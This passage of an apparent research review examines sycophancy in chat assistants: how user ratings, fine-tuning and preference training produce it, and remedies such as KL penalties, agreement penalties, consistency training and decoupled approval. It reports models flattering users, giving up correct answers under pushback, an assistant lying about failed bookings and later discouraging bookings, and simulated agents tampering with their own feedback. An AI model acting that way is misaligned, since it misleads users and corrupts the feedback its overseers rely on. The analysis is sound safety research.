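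Users' willingness to return matters even if a company doesn't train on ratings, because the company can also consider usage when choosing which version to release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

The evidence that training on approval changes a model is stronger because of Meta's experiment and the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but neither measured how much real users' ratings increase sycophancy.

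### Do users' later ratings change?

All the participants who rated sycophantic answers had just received them, so their ratings mix standing bias with any carry-over. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot left people about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. Carry-over would occur if that conviction made them more likely to think the chatbot's answer was correct. But people who wanted approval from the start would give the same ratings. Researchers could separate the two by randomly giving people flattery or candor and then having everyone rate the same further answer. They could look for drift by doing this after weeks of use. No published experiment appears to have done either.

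The closest evidence comes from a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 participants. Some had no assistant, and the rest talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one in 12 sessions. People with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral assistant. Their other ratings of the sessions stayed flat or fell slightly. Because participants rated only the assistant they used, the trial can't show whether weeks of flattery would lower someone's opinion of a candid answer.

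One result suggests that flattery can change people's standards. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If a flattering assistant makes friends seem less understanding, it might also make a candid assistant seem cold, but this is speculation.

Other evidence suggests that warmth loses its appeal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that adjusted a model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point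 scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others.

That is the opposite of a growing preference for warmth. But people also became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. A reward based on ratings might therefore favour warmth less over time, while one based on continued use might favour it more. The trial did not directly vary agreement or praise, and a warm assistant can still disagree.

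People's standards for AI answers change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It included only models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting does not explain the increase. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

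These voters became harder to satisfy, but that doesn't show that they became fonder of flattery. The steady share doesn't rule that out either, because the analysis ranked models by strength, not sycophancy. Chen and colleagues also looked for a short-lived effect and found that seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. The same method could test whether flattery in one comparison affects the next verdict, since the website, not the voter, chooses which models appear, but it would need a sycophancy score for each model.

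People's stated preferences for assistants seem fairly stable. In 2025, *PRISM-X* showed participants the preferences they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still applied, although the proportion using AI daily had risen from about 5% to 32%. But people can easily agree with their own earlier statements, and someone who sincerely asks for honest criticism may still give it a low rating.

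### Sycophancy in models trained on fixed data

Researchers can also measure a model's sycophancy after each stage of training: pretraining to predict text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. If approval were the main cause, most of the increase should come in the preference stage.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open model families whose developers had released a version from each training stage. The three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, agrees with a user's stated opinion, and protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

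| Benchmark | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agreeing with an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
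| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

After fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by only about 0.3 points on average.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training on opinions, because a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50% on that benchmark. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 already had about 83% of its final excess agreement after fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest increase on this benchmark, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method designed for answers that a program can check. A late increase in agreement therefore may not come from preference data.

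Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activations between agreeing and disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated that average difference. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about equally per example in two of the three model families, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from fine-tuning. Within the preference pairs, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data favored sycophancy even though the benchmark scores often didn't rise. These activation scores are correlations and don't prove that a dataset caused the behavior.

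Yao and colleagues, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the claim reduced the model's lead for its own answer. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a model that favours C over B by 20 to 1 has a lead of about 3. A claim that reduces this lead by 2 leaves odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the model still answers C. The same reduction would change the answer of a model whose lead was 1.5.

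By this measure, base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave a professor's claims more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten comparisons between kinds of claim, base models and the released models trained from them showed differences in the same direction in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this deference has little to do with pleasing anyone, since mentioning option B without endorsing it made the models more likely to choose it.

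The training stages differed more in conversation. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave in more often than its base model, starting with the fine-tuned one. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give in less often and OLMo 2 more often.

The two studies' results for base models seem to conflict. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, base models often abandoned correct answers. Those tests used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, and another model judged the free-form replies. Base models may give way easily to an argument but not to a bare objection. Other research also has conflicting results for the later stages of training. Yao and colleagues cite Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that the tendency to give way to a challenge grows mainly during preference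 training.

These results complicate the best-known explanation of sycophancy, from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found it across several commercial assistants and traced it to a standing bias in raters and reward models. That bias is real, and the chosen answers in the open datasets are consistent with it. However, they began with models that had already been fine-tuned, so they could show that preference training amplifies sycophancy but not how much was there before.

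### What fixed datasets leave open

SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were fine-tuned and preference-trained on published datasets, so users could not influence the training by reacting to the model's answers. The small effect of preference training on sycophancy in these models therefore does not rule out a large effect of live ratings in ChatGPT. Yao and colleagues also tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but did not trace how their developers had collected the later training data.

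A direct test would train the same fine-tuned model twice, once with users' ratings and once without, and measure the sycophancy of both versions. Meta ran nearly this experiment but did not measure sycophancy. The test would also need to use conversations like those in training, because standard benchmarks missed much of the harm that Williams and colleagues found.

Still, a live loop isn't necessary for high scores. After fine-tuning alone, all three open models scored above 70% on the benchmark for protecting a user's self-image. If commercial assistants resemble them, a developer could completely stop answers from influencing ratings and still have a sycophantic assistant.

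Fine-tuning data might, however, carry the effects of earlier feedback. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of it. Perhaps users rewarded an earlier assistant for flattery, that assistant then wrote agreeable example answers, and a new model learned from them. This is conjecture, because the companies have not published enough about the earlier models for anyone to trace the influence. Instructions to write helpful, friendly examples could produce the same tone without any feedback from users.

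Researchers could test the idea by fine-tuning two copies of one base model, one on answers that another model wrote before its preference training and the other on answers it wrote afterward. If the second copy were more sycophantic, some of the sycophancy that now appears to come from fine-tuning would have originated in the approval used to train the other model. A developer who broke the feedback loop with its own users would still import that sycophancy through the fine-tuning data.

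## How far do remedies go that leave the loop in place?

Most published remedies for sycophancy correct the reward, limit how strongly training optimises for it, or change the model that training starts from. They can reduce sycophancy substantially. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score in its reward, and in early tests sycophantic answers were about 70% less common than with GPT-4o. These remedies also address two causes that loop remedies don't: raters' existing bias, and the sycophancy a model acquires before anyone rates its answers. But they treat the raters' judgement as fixed, so they don't stop the assistant's answers from changing it.

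One formula shows where each remedy acts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the usual training objective as

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where r is the score, π the assistant in training and π_base the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over the assistant's own answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the assistant comes to favour answers that the starting model rarely gave. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r − β · log(π / π_base) must be the same for every answer to a prompt. It follows that

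π(y | x) is proportional to π_base(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

A larger β therefore keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues use the same expression, except that they multiply the score by β instead of dividing by it.) Developers can raise β, correct r or improve π_base.

### A stronger pull towards the starting model

In the example of the flawed business plan, flattery scores 5 and candour 3 when the rating includes both standing bias and carry-over. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(2/β).

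| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattery after training, from 50% | Flattery after training, from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 73% | 86% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 62% | 79% |

The multiplier stays above 1 however large β becomes, so the KL penalty weakens the preference for flattery without reversing it. The penalty weakens good preferences just as much. If a correct answer scores two points more than a wrong one, raising β from 2 to 4 also cuts the share of correct answers from 73% to 62%.

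The last column matters because the starting model is often already sycophantic. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested were, on average, about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. A penalty for moving away from a sycophantic starting model helps preserve its sycophancy.

How strongly β restrains the model depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Repeated training can also undo this restraint. If developers start each round from the previous round's model, the multipliers compound, and four rounds at β = 4 produce as much flattery as one round at β = 1, even if the raters never change. Developers can avoid this by measuring divergence from the original model in every round.

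### When a learned reward amplifies agreement

Real models can agree or disagree in many ways, and each version gets its own score. Shapira and colleagues work out when training on such a reward makes agreement more common. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the endorsing answers and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. After training, the share of endorsing answers is

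p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

This is greater than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), so training has little effect on a model that already corrects the error almost every time.

Because m₁ and m₀ average exponentials, a few very high scores can dominate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 6. Correcting answers then score higher on average, 1 against 0.6. If half the starting model's answers endorse the error, training at β = 10 reduces that share slightly, to 49.5%. Training at β = 1 raises it to 94%, because the assistant learns to give the rare endorsing answers that score 6. A strong KL penalty therefore keeps training from favouring agreement when the reward model overvalues a few odd answers, but not when it scores flattery higher on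 average, as in the business plan example.

When training is gentle, only the average scores of endorsing and correcting answers matter, and Shapira and colleagues trace those to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, the gap between the two averages equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average, because a few comparisons in which raters firmly reject an agreeable falsehood can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if endorsing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so correcting answers score higher. This suggests collecting more ratings on errors that raters can recognize with confidence, although Shapira and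 colleagues do not test that.

### Penalties on agreement

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses the user's false belief. They look for the model closest to the ordinarily trained one, measured by KL divergence, that endorses false beliefs no more often than the starting model. The answer is unique:

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀) if m₁ is greater than m₀, and λ = 0 otherwise.

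For the business plan, where each kind of answer has a single score, λ is 2 at every β. If flattery counts as endorsing the owner's belief that the plan is sound, this penalty makes the scores equal and keeps flattery at its starting share of 50%. In the example with rare high scores, λ is about 2.7 at β = 1.

By design, the correction only stops preference training from making the model more sycophantic, so a model that flattered 70% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. A developer who wants less flattery has to choose a larger λ and give up more of the original reward. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This controls agreement on average, but it can still increase on some prompts.

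Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction. The main practical difficulty is building a detector that recognizes endorsement even when the user only implies a belief and the answer supports it through selective emphasis. They warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

An earlier experiment shows that such a penalty can work under mild conditions. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to give each answer a sycophancy score S based on a reward model's internal activations. They replaced the reward R with R − λS and set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

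The probe was trained on about 400 labelled examples. When trained only on opinion questions, it classified all agreement as sycophancy, including agreement that the earth is round. Questions with known answers were therefore added, in which agreeing with a user who was right was not labelled as sycophancy.

They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it in some prompts that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it. For each prompt they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the corrected one.

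Choosing the best of 32 answers puts much less pressure on the probe than reinforcement learning does, because the model is never trained on the answers that score well. The test was also close to the probe's training data, which included a set of feedback on poems. With another reward model, trained only on synthetic preferences, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

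OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the same idea applied to a commercial product. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce sycophancy, but it considers further training more effective. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the scores as a reward signal.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
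| Sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Prevalence in early live tests, free users | baseline | 69% lower | n/a |
| Prevalence in early live tests, paid users | baseline | 75% lower | n/a |

These are the most impressive figures for any remedy in commercial use. The live tests are more informative, because a model can do well on fixed messages but behave differently in real conversations. However, OpenAI compared two different models rather than GPT-5 with and without the score, so other changes may account for some of the improvement. A measure that resembles the training reward would also miss any sycophancy that the reward misses.

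OpenAI achieved this while still using feedback from users in training. GPT-5 includes a router that decides which model answers a message, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as how often users prefer a response and when they switch models. The pressure for warmth also continued after the scores fell, since complaints that GPT-5 was cold influenced later versions.

### When a penalty moves the problem elsewhere

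Penalising one fault can make another more common, even if the detector works as intended. In an invented example, a user can receive open flattery, subtle flattery or candour. The starting model gives each a third of the time, β is 1, and a detector subtracts 2.5 points from open flattery but misses the subtle kind.

| Answer | Original score | Share after training | Score with penalty | Share after training with penalty |
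|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 5 | 57% | 2.5 | 10% |
| Subtle flattery | 4.5 | 35% | 4.5 | 74% |
| Candour | 3 | 8% | 3 | 16% |

Flattery of both kinds has fallen only from 92% to 84%, but a developer who counts only open flattery will report a fall from 57% to 10%. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their filter stopped an assistant from lying about failed bookings. The assistant began to talk users out of booking instead.

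Lamparth and colleagues call this shift from one fault to another reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by penalizing length, not sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against a public reward model and subtracted points for every hundred tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

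They also prove that developers can't detect this by scoring a fixed set of answers. On such a set, a correction that works, one that shifts the problem and one that makes answers worse overall can produce identical results, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. This happens because the corrected reward leads the trained model to write different answers, and the fault may appear only in those. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out.

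They advise testing a correction on answers from models optimized against it, starting from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Papadatos and Freedman examined answers selected under their corrected reward, but their main results cover only how closely the feedback followed the user's opinion. It would also be worth checking whether a sycophancy penalty has made the model vague or needlessly critical of good work.

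### Teaching the model to ignore the user's opinion

Training data can reduce sycophancy before the reward has any effect. Jerry Wei and colleagues tried this in 2023 with synthetic examples in which the correct answer did not depend on the user's stated opinion. According to Papadatos and Freedman, fine-tuning four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on these examples reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions about language research, but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

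Consistency training needs fewer prepared answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions and wrote a second version of each in which the user said they preferred a wrong option. They recorded the model's own answer to the plain question, then fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the second version too. A variant trains the model's internal activations for the second version to match those for the plain question over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

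They compared these methods with two alternatives. One was fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer its answer to the plain question over its answer to the same question with the user's opinion added. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong option the user suggested, on questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test.

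| Model | Before | Old answers | DPO | Consistent activations | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Consistency training improved every model, by about 12 points on both 27B models but by at most 3 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest. DPO worked best on the smallest model and made Gemini considerably worse. Training on old answers did even more harm to Gemini's general ability, cutting its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas training on its own answers lowered it by about one point. Anti-sycophancy data can therefore become outdated even if the raters don't change,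 because the model has become more capable than the one that wrote the data.

Consistency training depends on the model behaving well when the user expresses no opinion. If a model praises every business plan, whoever wrote it, there is no candid answer for it to learn from, and the training may make the praise more uniform. The tests used prompts that stated an opinion along with a question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* suggests that deferring to such opinions has a different origin from giving in when a user objects to an answer, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

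Still, changes to training data can reduce sycophancy that arises before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude from their measurements that developers should start with the data for pretraining and fine-tuning. A remedy aimed only at the feedback loop would leave this early sycophancy in place, along with the bias raters already have. A penalty on flattery or better-informed raters could counter that bias.

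But later training on a biased reward can undo the improvement from better data. If better data reduces flattery from 50% to 20%, one round of training on the business-plan scores at β = 1 raises it to 65%. For the data remedy to work, it has to come after that training or be combined with a corrected reward.

### Why a correction can go stale

The formula for λ treats the raters' preferences as fixed. In a closed loop those preferences may change, so a penalty that was large enough for last month's ratings may be too small for this month's.

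Suppose the developers of the business-plan assistant subtract 2.5 points from flattery's score, which exceeds its lead of 2 over candour. Each round, they retrain from the same starting model, with equal starting odds and β = 1, using fresh ratings and the same penalty. Candour now scores half a point more than flattery, but 38% of answers are still flattering because training only shifts the odds. Those answers keep changing users' tastes. If the standing bias b grows by 0.5 in a round of pure flattery, and proportionally less in a mixed round, the share of flattering answers over five rounds is 38%, 42%, 48%, 53% and 60%. By the fourth round, the penalty no longer cancels flattery's lead.

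The growth rate is invented, and nobody has shown that users' standards change like this. They could also change in the other direction. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions. If flattery loses its appeal in the same way, a penalty set earlier will become too strong and could make the assistant needlessly negative.

Developers can refit the penalty after each round. With a perfect detector, this would keep flattery at the chosen level whatever had caused users to reward it, so drift alone doesn't make the method fail. But a detector usually learns from human labels. If the labellers have become used to effusive answers, they may stop noticing flattery, and the detector will learn their new standard. Written criteria or labellers who rarely use the assistant would reduce this risk.

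Carry-over creates another gap, because it rewards anything that puts users in a generous mood. That may include agreement, but also reassurance, jokes or a well-timed compliment about something unrelated. A penalty on agreement doesn't address the others, and a developer would hardly want to penalize them all, since many are harmless in themselves. The reward would still favour them for their effect on the rating rather than their value to the user.

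The tests that Lamparth and colleagues recommend would show how the new model's answers differ, but not whether its users now judge answers differently. Developers would have to test that with the missing experiment on drift, in which flattered and unflattered users rate the same answers. If the flattered users rated flattery more favourably, refitting the penalty to their ratings would compensate for that shift in judgement but wouldn't prevent further shifts.

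## How does rating answers that were not sent remove the incentive to flatter?

With decoupled approval, the user receives one answer and rates another that the assistant sampled independently. Flattery in the sent answer may still make the user rate more generously, but the higher rating goes to the other answer, whether candid or flattering, so it doesn't reinforce flattery in particular. Uesato and colleagues proved that this works if the sent answer shifts all ratings by the same amount. In their simulated 3D world, decoupled approval also reduced tampering to the level of an agent with a reward it couldn't tamper with. The method doesn't correct a user's standing preference for flattery. The experiments involved neither language models nor human raters.

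### The business plan with two answers

In the flawed business plan example, raters give candour an approval of 3 and flattery 2, including their standing bias. A user who has received flattery adds 3 to the next rating. Suppose the assistant sends each kind of answer half the time and picks the answer to be rated by a separate coin toss. The four combinations of sent and rated answer are then equally likely.

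| Sent answer | Rated answer | Approval | Carry-over | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Candid | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Candid | Flattering | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flattering | Candid | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Across all the cases, candid answers receive an average rating of 4.5 and flattering ones 3.5, so training favours candour. Ordinary training includes only the cases in which the rated answer matches the one sent. In those cases flattering answers are rated 5 and candid ones 3, so training favours flattery.

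Sending flattery more often doesn't improve its rating relative to candour either. If the assistant sent it 90% of the time, the average ratings would rise to 5.7 for candour and 4.7 for flattery, and candour would still lead by one point.

That one point is the difference in approval, so the standing bias still counts in flattery's favour.

### Where the idea came from

Decoupled approval combines two earlier ideas, approval-directed agents and myopic optimization. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. These agents choose the action that a human overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. Because the rating already allows for the action's expected consequences, the agent can optimize myopically, treating each step separately and getting no credit for later ratings. *MONA* (2025) applies the same combination to reward hacking that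 takes several steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that the action the overseer rates can differ from the one the agent takes.

The reason for making them differ comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which shows that no learning method is reliable if the true rewards and the errors in them could be anything. Take any world with rewards between 0 and 1, and imagine a mirror world in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.2, and so on. Suppose the errors in the mirror world reverse this change, so that the agent observes 0.9 when the true reward is 0.1. The agent then sees the same data in both worlds and behaves identically, so the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. No agent's worst-case shortfall can therefore be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

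An agent can still fail when it is designed to allow for corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues also studied an agent that treats each observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Even in easy environments with at most two corrupt states, this agent could end up with almost the largest possible shortfall in true reward, because it had no way to find out which states were corrupt.

An agent ordinarily learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If being there inflates the reward, the agent never sees evidence that the true reward is lower. A chat assistant has the same problem when the only people who rate a flattering answer are those it has just flattered.

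Their solution, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent observe the reward of one state from another. If at most q states give corrupt observations, and the agent can observe a given reward from more than 2q states, most of those observations will be correct. For example, if only one state gives corrupt observations, it is enough to observe the reward from three states.

A majority vote is little use against an assistant that flatters most of its users, because most of the ratings would be inflated. Uesato and colleagues instead assume that every rating may be wrong, but that the error is the same for all the answers a user might rate. This assumption fits carry-over better, because a good mood can affect every user's ratings without changing the order of the answers.

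In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent receives feedback on a randomly chosen state. Decoupled approval changes this to feedback on the current state and an action the agent might well have taken there, so raters don't spend time on situations that never arise. Counterfactual oracles apply a stricter separation by never training on an output that a human supervisor has seen.

### A decision process with corrupt feedback

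Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. Kumar and colleagues extend this to a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, written (S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c).

| Symbol | Meaning | For a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S, A | Possible states and actions | The conversation and the user's state of mind; the possible answers |
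| p, f | How the process starts, and how actions change the state | How a conversation opens, and how an answer affects the user |
| r, γ | True reward, and the weight on later rewards | What answers are really worth to the user |
| K, D | Possible queries and feedback | Answers the user could rate, and the ratings |
| c | Corruption function | How the user's state of mind distorts a rating |

At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a and submits a query k. The true feedback is δ(s, k), where δ is a function chosen by the agent's designers. The action moves the world to a new state s′, and the feedback the agent receives is c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). The action can therefore distort the feedback by changing s′, even if the feedback is about something other than a. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is always the action itself, so k = a.

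The model keeps the true reward r separate from the feedback δ. Researchers use r to judge how well the agent did, but the agent never observes it. The feedback could be a reward, a demonstration of the right action, or some other kind of advice.

Uesato and colleagues represent a person's approval as δ, where δ(s, a₁) is greater than δ(s, a₂) whenever the person prefers action a₁ to a₂ in state s. In their theory, they assume that people understand consequences well enough that taking the most approved action at each step produces the highest true reward overall. This rules out any standing bias strong enough to make raters prefer flattery. Their method therefore protects the raters' approval from distortion but does not ensure that the approval is worth following.

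They also assume that the corruption is additive and query-independent:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c_s′.

Here d is the true feedback and c_s′ is a fixed offset for the state s′. The offset can be arbitrarily large and can depend on the sent answer, but not on the rated one.

### The algorithm, and why the offset drops out

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a chat assistant, the policy π_θ is the model itself, with adjustable parameters θ. The main algorithm, decoupled approval policy gradients, repeats five steps:

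1. Observe the current state s, such as a user's question about a business plan.
2. Sample an answer a to send and, independently, an answer k to rate, both from π_θ.
3. Send a, which moves the user to state s′.
4. Collect the user's rating of k, which is δ(s, k) + c_s′.
5. Add α · (rating) · ∇log π_θ(k | s) to the parameters, where α sets the size of the step.

The term ∇log π_θ(k | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make k more probable. Statisticians call it the score function, which is unrelated to a reward model's scores. A high rating moves the parameters further in that direction than a low one. The sent answer a affects step 5 only through the rating. If the algorithm used the same answer for both purposes in step 2, it would be an ordinary policy gradient method.

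To see what the algorithm learns, take the average of the update, leaving out α:

E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) · ∇log π_θ(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c_s′ · ∇log π_θ(k | s)].

The first term on the right is the update that undistorted approval would produce, so the proof only has to show that the other term is zero. The offset c_s′ depends on the sent answer, which the algorithm sampled independently of k. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages:

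E[c_s′ · ∇log π_θ(k | s)] = E[c_s′] · E[∇log π_θ(k | s)].

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

E[∇log π_θ(k | s)] = Σ_k π_θ(k | s) · ∇π_θ(k | s) / π_θ(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π_θ(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π_θ(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making some answers more probable makes others less probable by the same total. If an offset is equally likely to accompany any rated answer, its effects on these probabilities cancel on average. In ordinary training k = a, so the offset and the score function depend on the same answer. The average of their product then no longer equals the product of their averages, and training favours answers with large offsets.

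The business plan example confirms this. Let p be the probability of flattery, and let training adjust its log-odds. The score function is then 1 − p when the rated answer is flattering and −p when it is candid, or +0.5 and −0.5 if the two are equally likely. Multiplying the four ratings in the first table by these values gives −1.5, +1, −3 and +2.5. The average is −0.25, so flattery becomes less common. Training without carry-over would also give −0.25. Ordinary training on the ratings with carry-over gives +0.5, which makes flattery more common.

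However, the offset cancels out only on average, and it makes individual updates noisier. Practical algorithms reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical rating. Subtracting the average rating of 4 makes the four updates +0.5, −1, −1 and +0.5, which still average −0.25. It would take about 36 ratings to put this average two standard errors below zero. Without carry-over, the baseline would be 2.5 and every update would be exactly −0.25. Decoupling therefore needs more ratings when the sent answers have a large effect on users' moods.

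Uesato and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. The first is that the average update never reduces expected approval in any state, which they prove for a policy that mixes two fixed policies, a case that includes the business-plan example. The second is that training ends at the policy with the highest approval. For policy gradients, this follows only if expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, so that training can't get stuck on a lower peak. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but their average update is still the same as it would be with undistorted approval.

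The proof doesn't require anyone to detect the influence. Unlike a penalty on flattery, decoupled approval therefore works even when a user doesn't realize that a compliment has made them more generous. Asking for approval before acting gives similar protection, but the action has to wait for the rater.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Decoupling can fail if ratings from different stages of training are mixed. Uesato and colleagues found this when they applied it to Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate Q(s, k) of the feedback for each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. After each rating, it moves the estimate for the rated action part of the way towards the rating.

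In a small example with two actions, the desired action has an approval of 1 and causes no offset, while the tampering action has an approval of 0 and causes an offset of 10. Even with independent sampling, the agent favoured tampering at almost every step.

Suppose the agent favours tampering. Most ratings then include the offset, so the tampering action gets about 10 and the desired action about 11. But the agent rarely asks about the desired action, so its estimate for that action rises slowly. When that estimate exceeds the one for tampering, the agent starts taking the desired action and asking about it. The offset disappears, the ratings fall to 1, and the estimate for the desired action drops quickly. The estimate for tampering is still close to 10, because the agent now rarely asks about it, so the agent goes back to tampering.

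At any single moment, the two samples are independent. But over all of training, the agent requests ratings of tampering most often in the periods when it tampers most often, so the inflated ratings go mainly to tampering. This is confounding, in which a common cause (here the changing policy) creates a correlation between things that don't affect each other.

An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of asking about that action. An action with a 10% chance of being asked about gets updates nine times as large as one with a 90% chance. On average, both estimates then move at the same rate whatever the current policy, and both take on the same share of the offset. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval.

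They ran each version 100 times on the small example, starting from random estimates. The agent favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without the correction, and no runs without decoupling. The policy gradient algorithm doesn't need the correction because the score function already divides by the probability of the rated answer.

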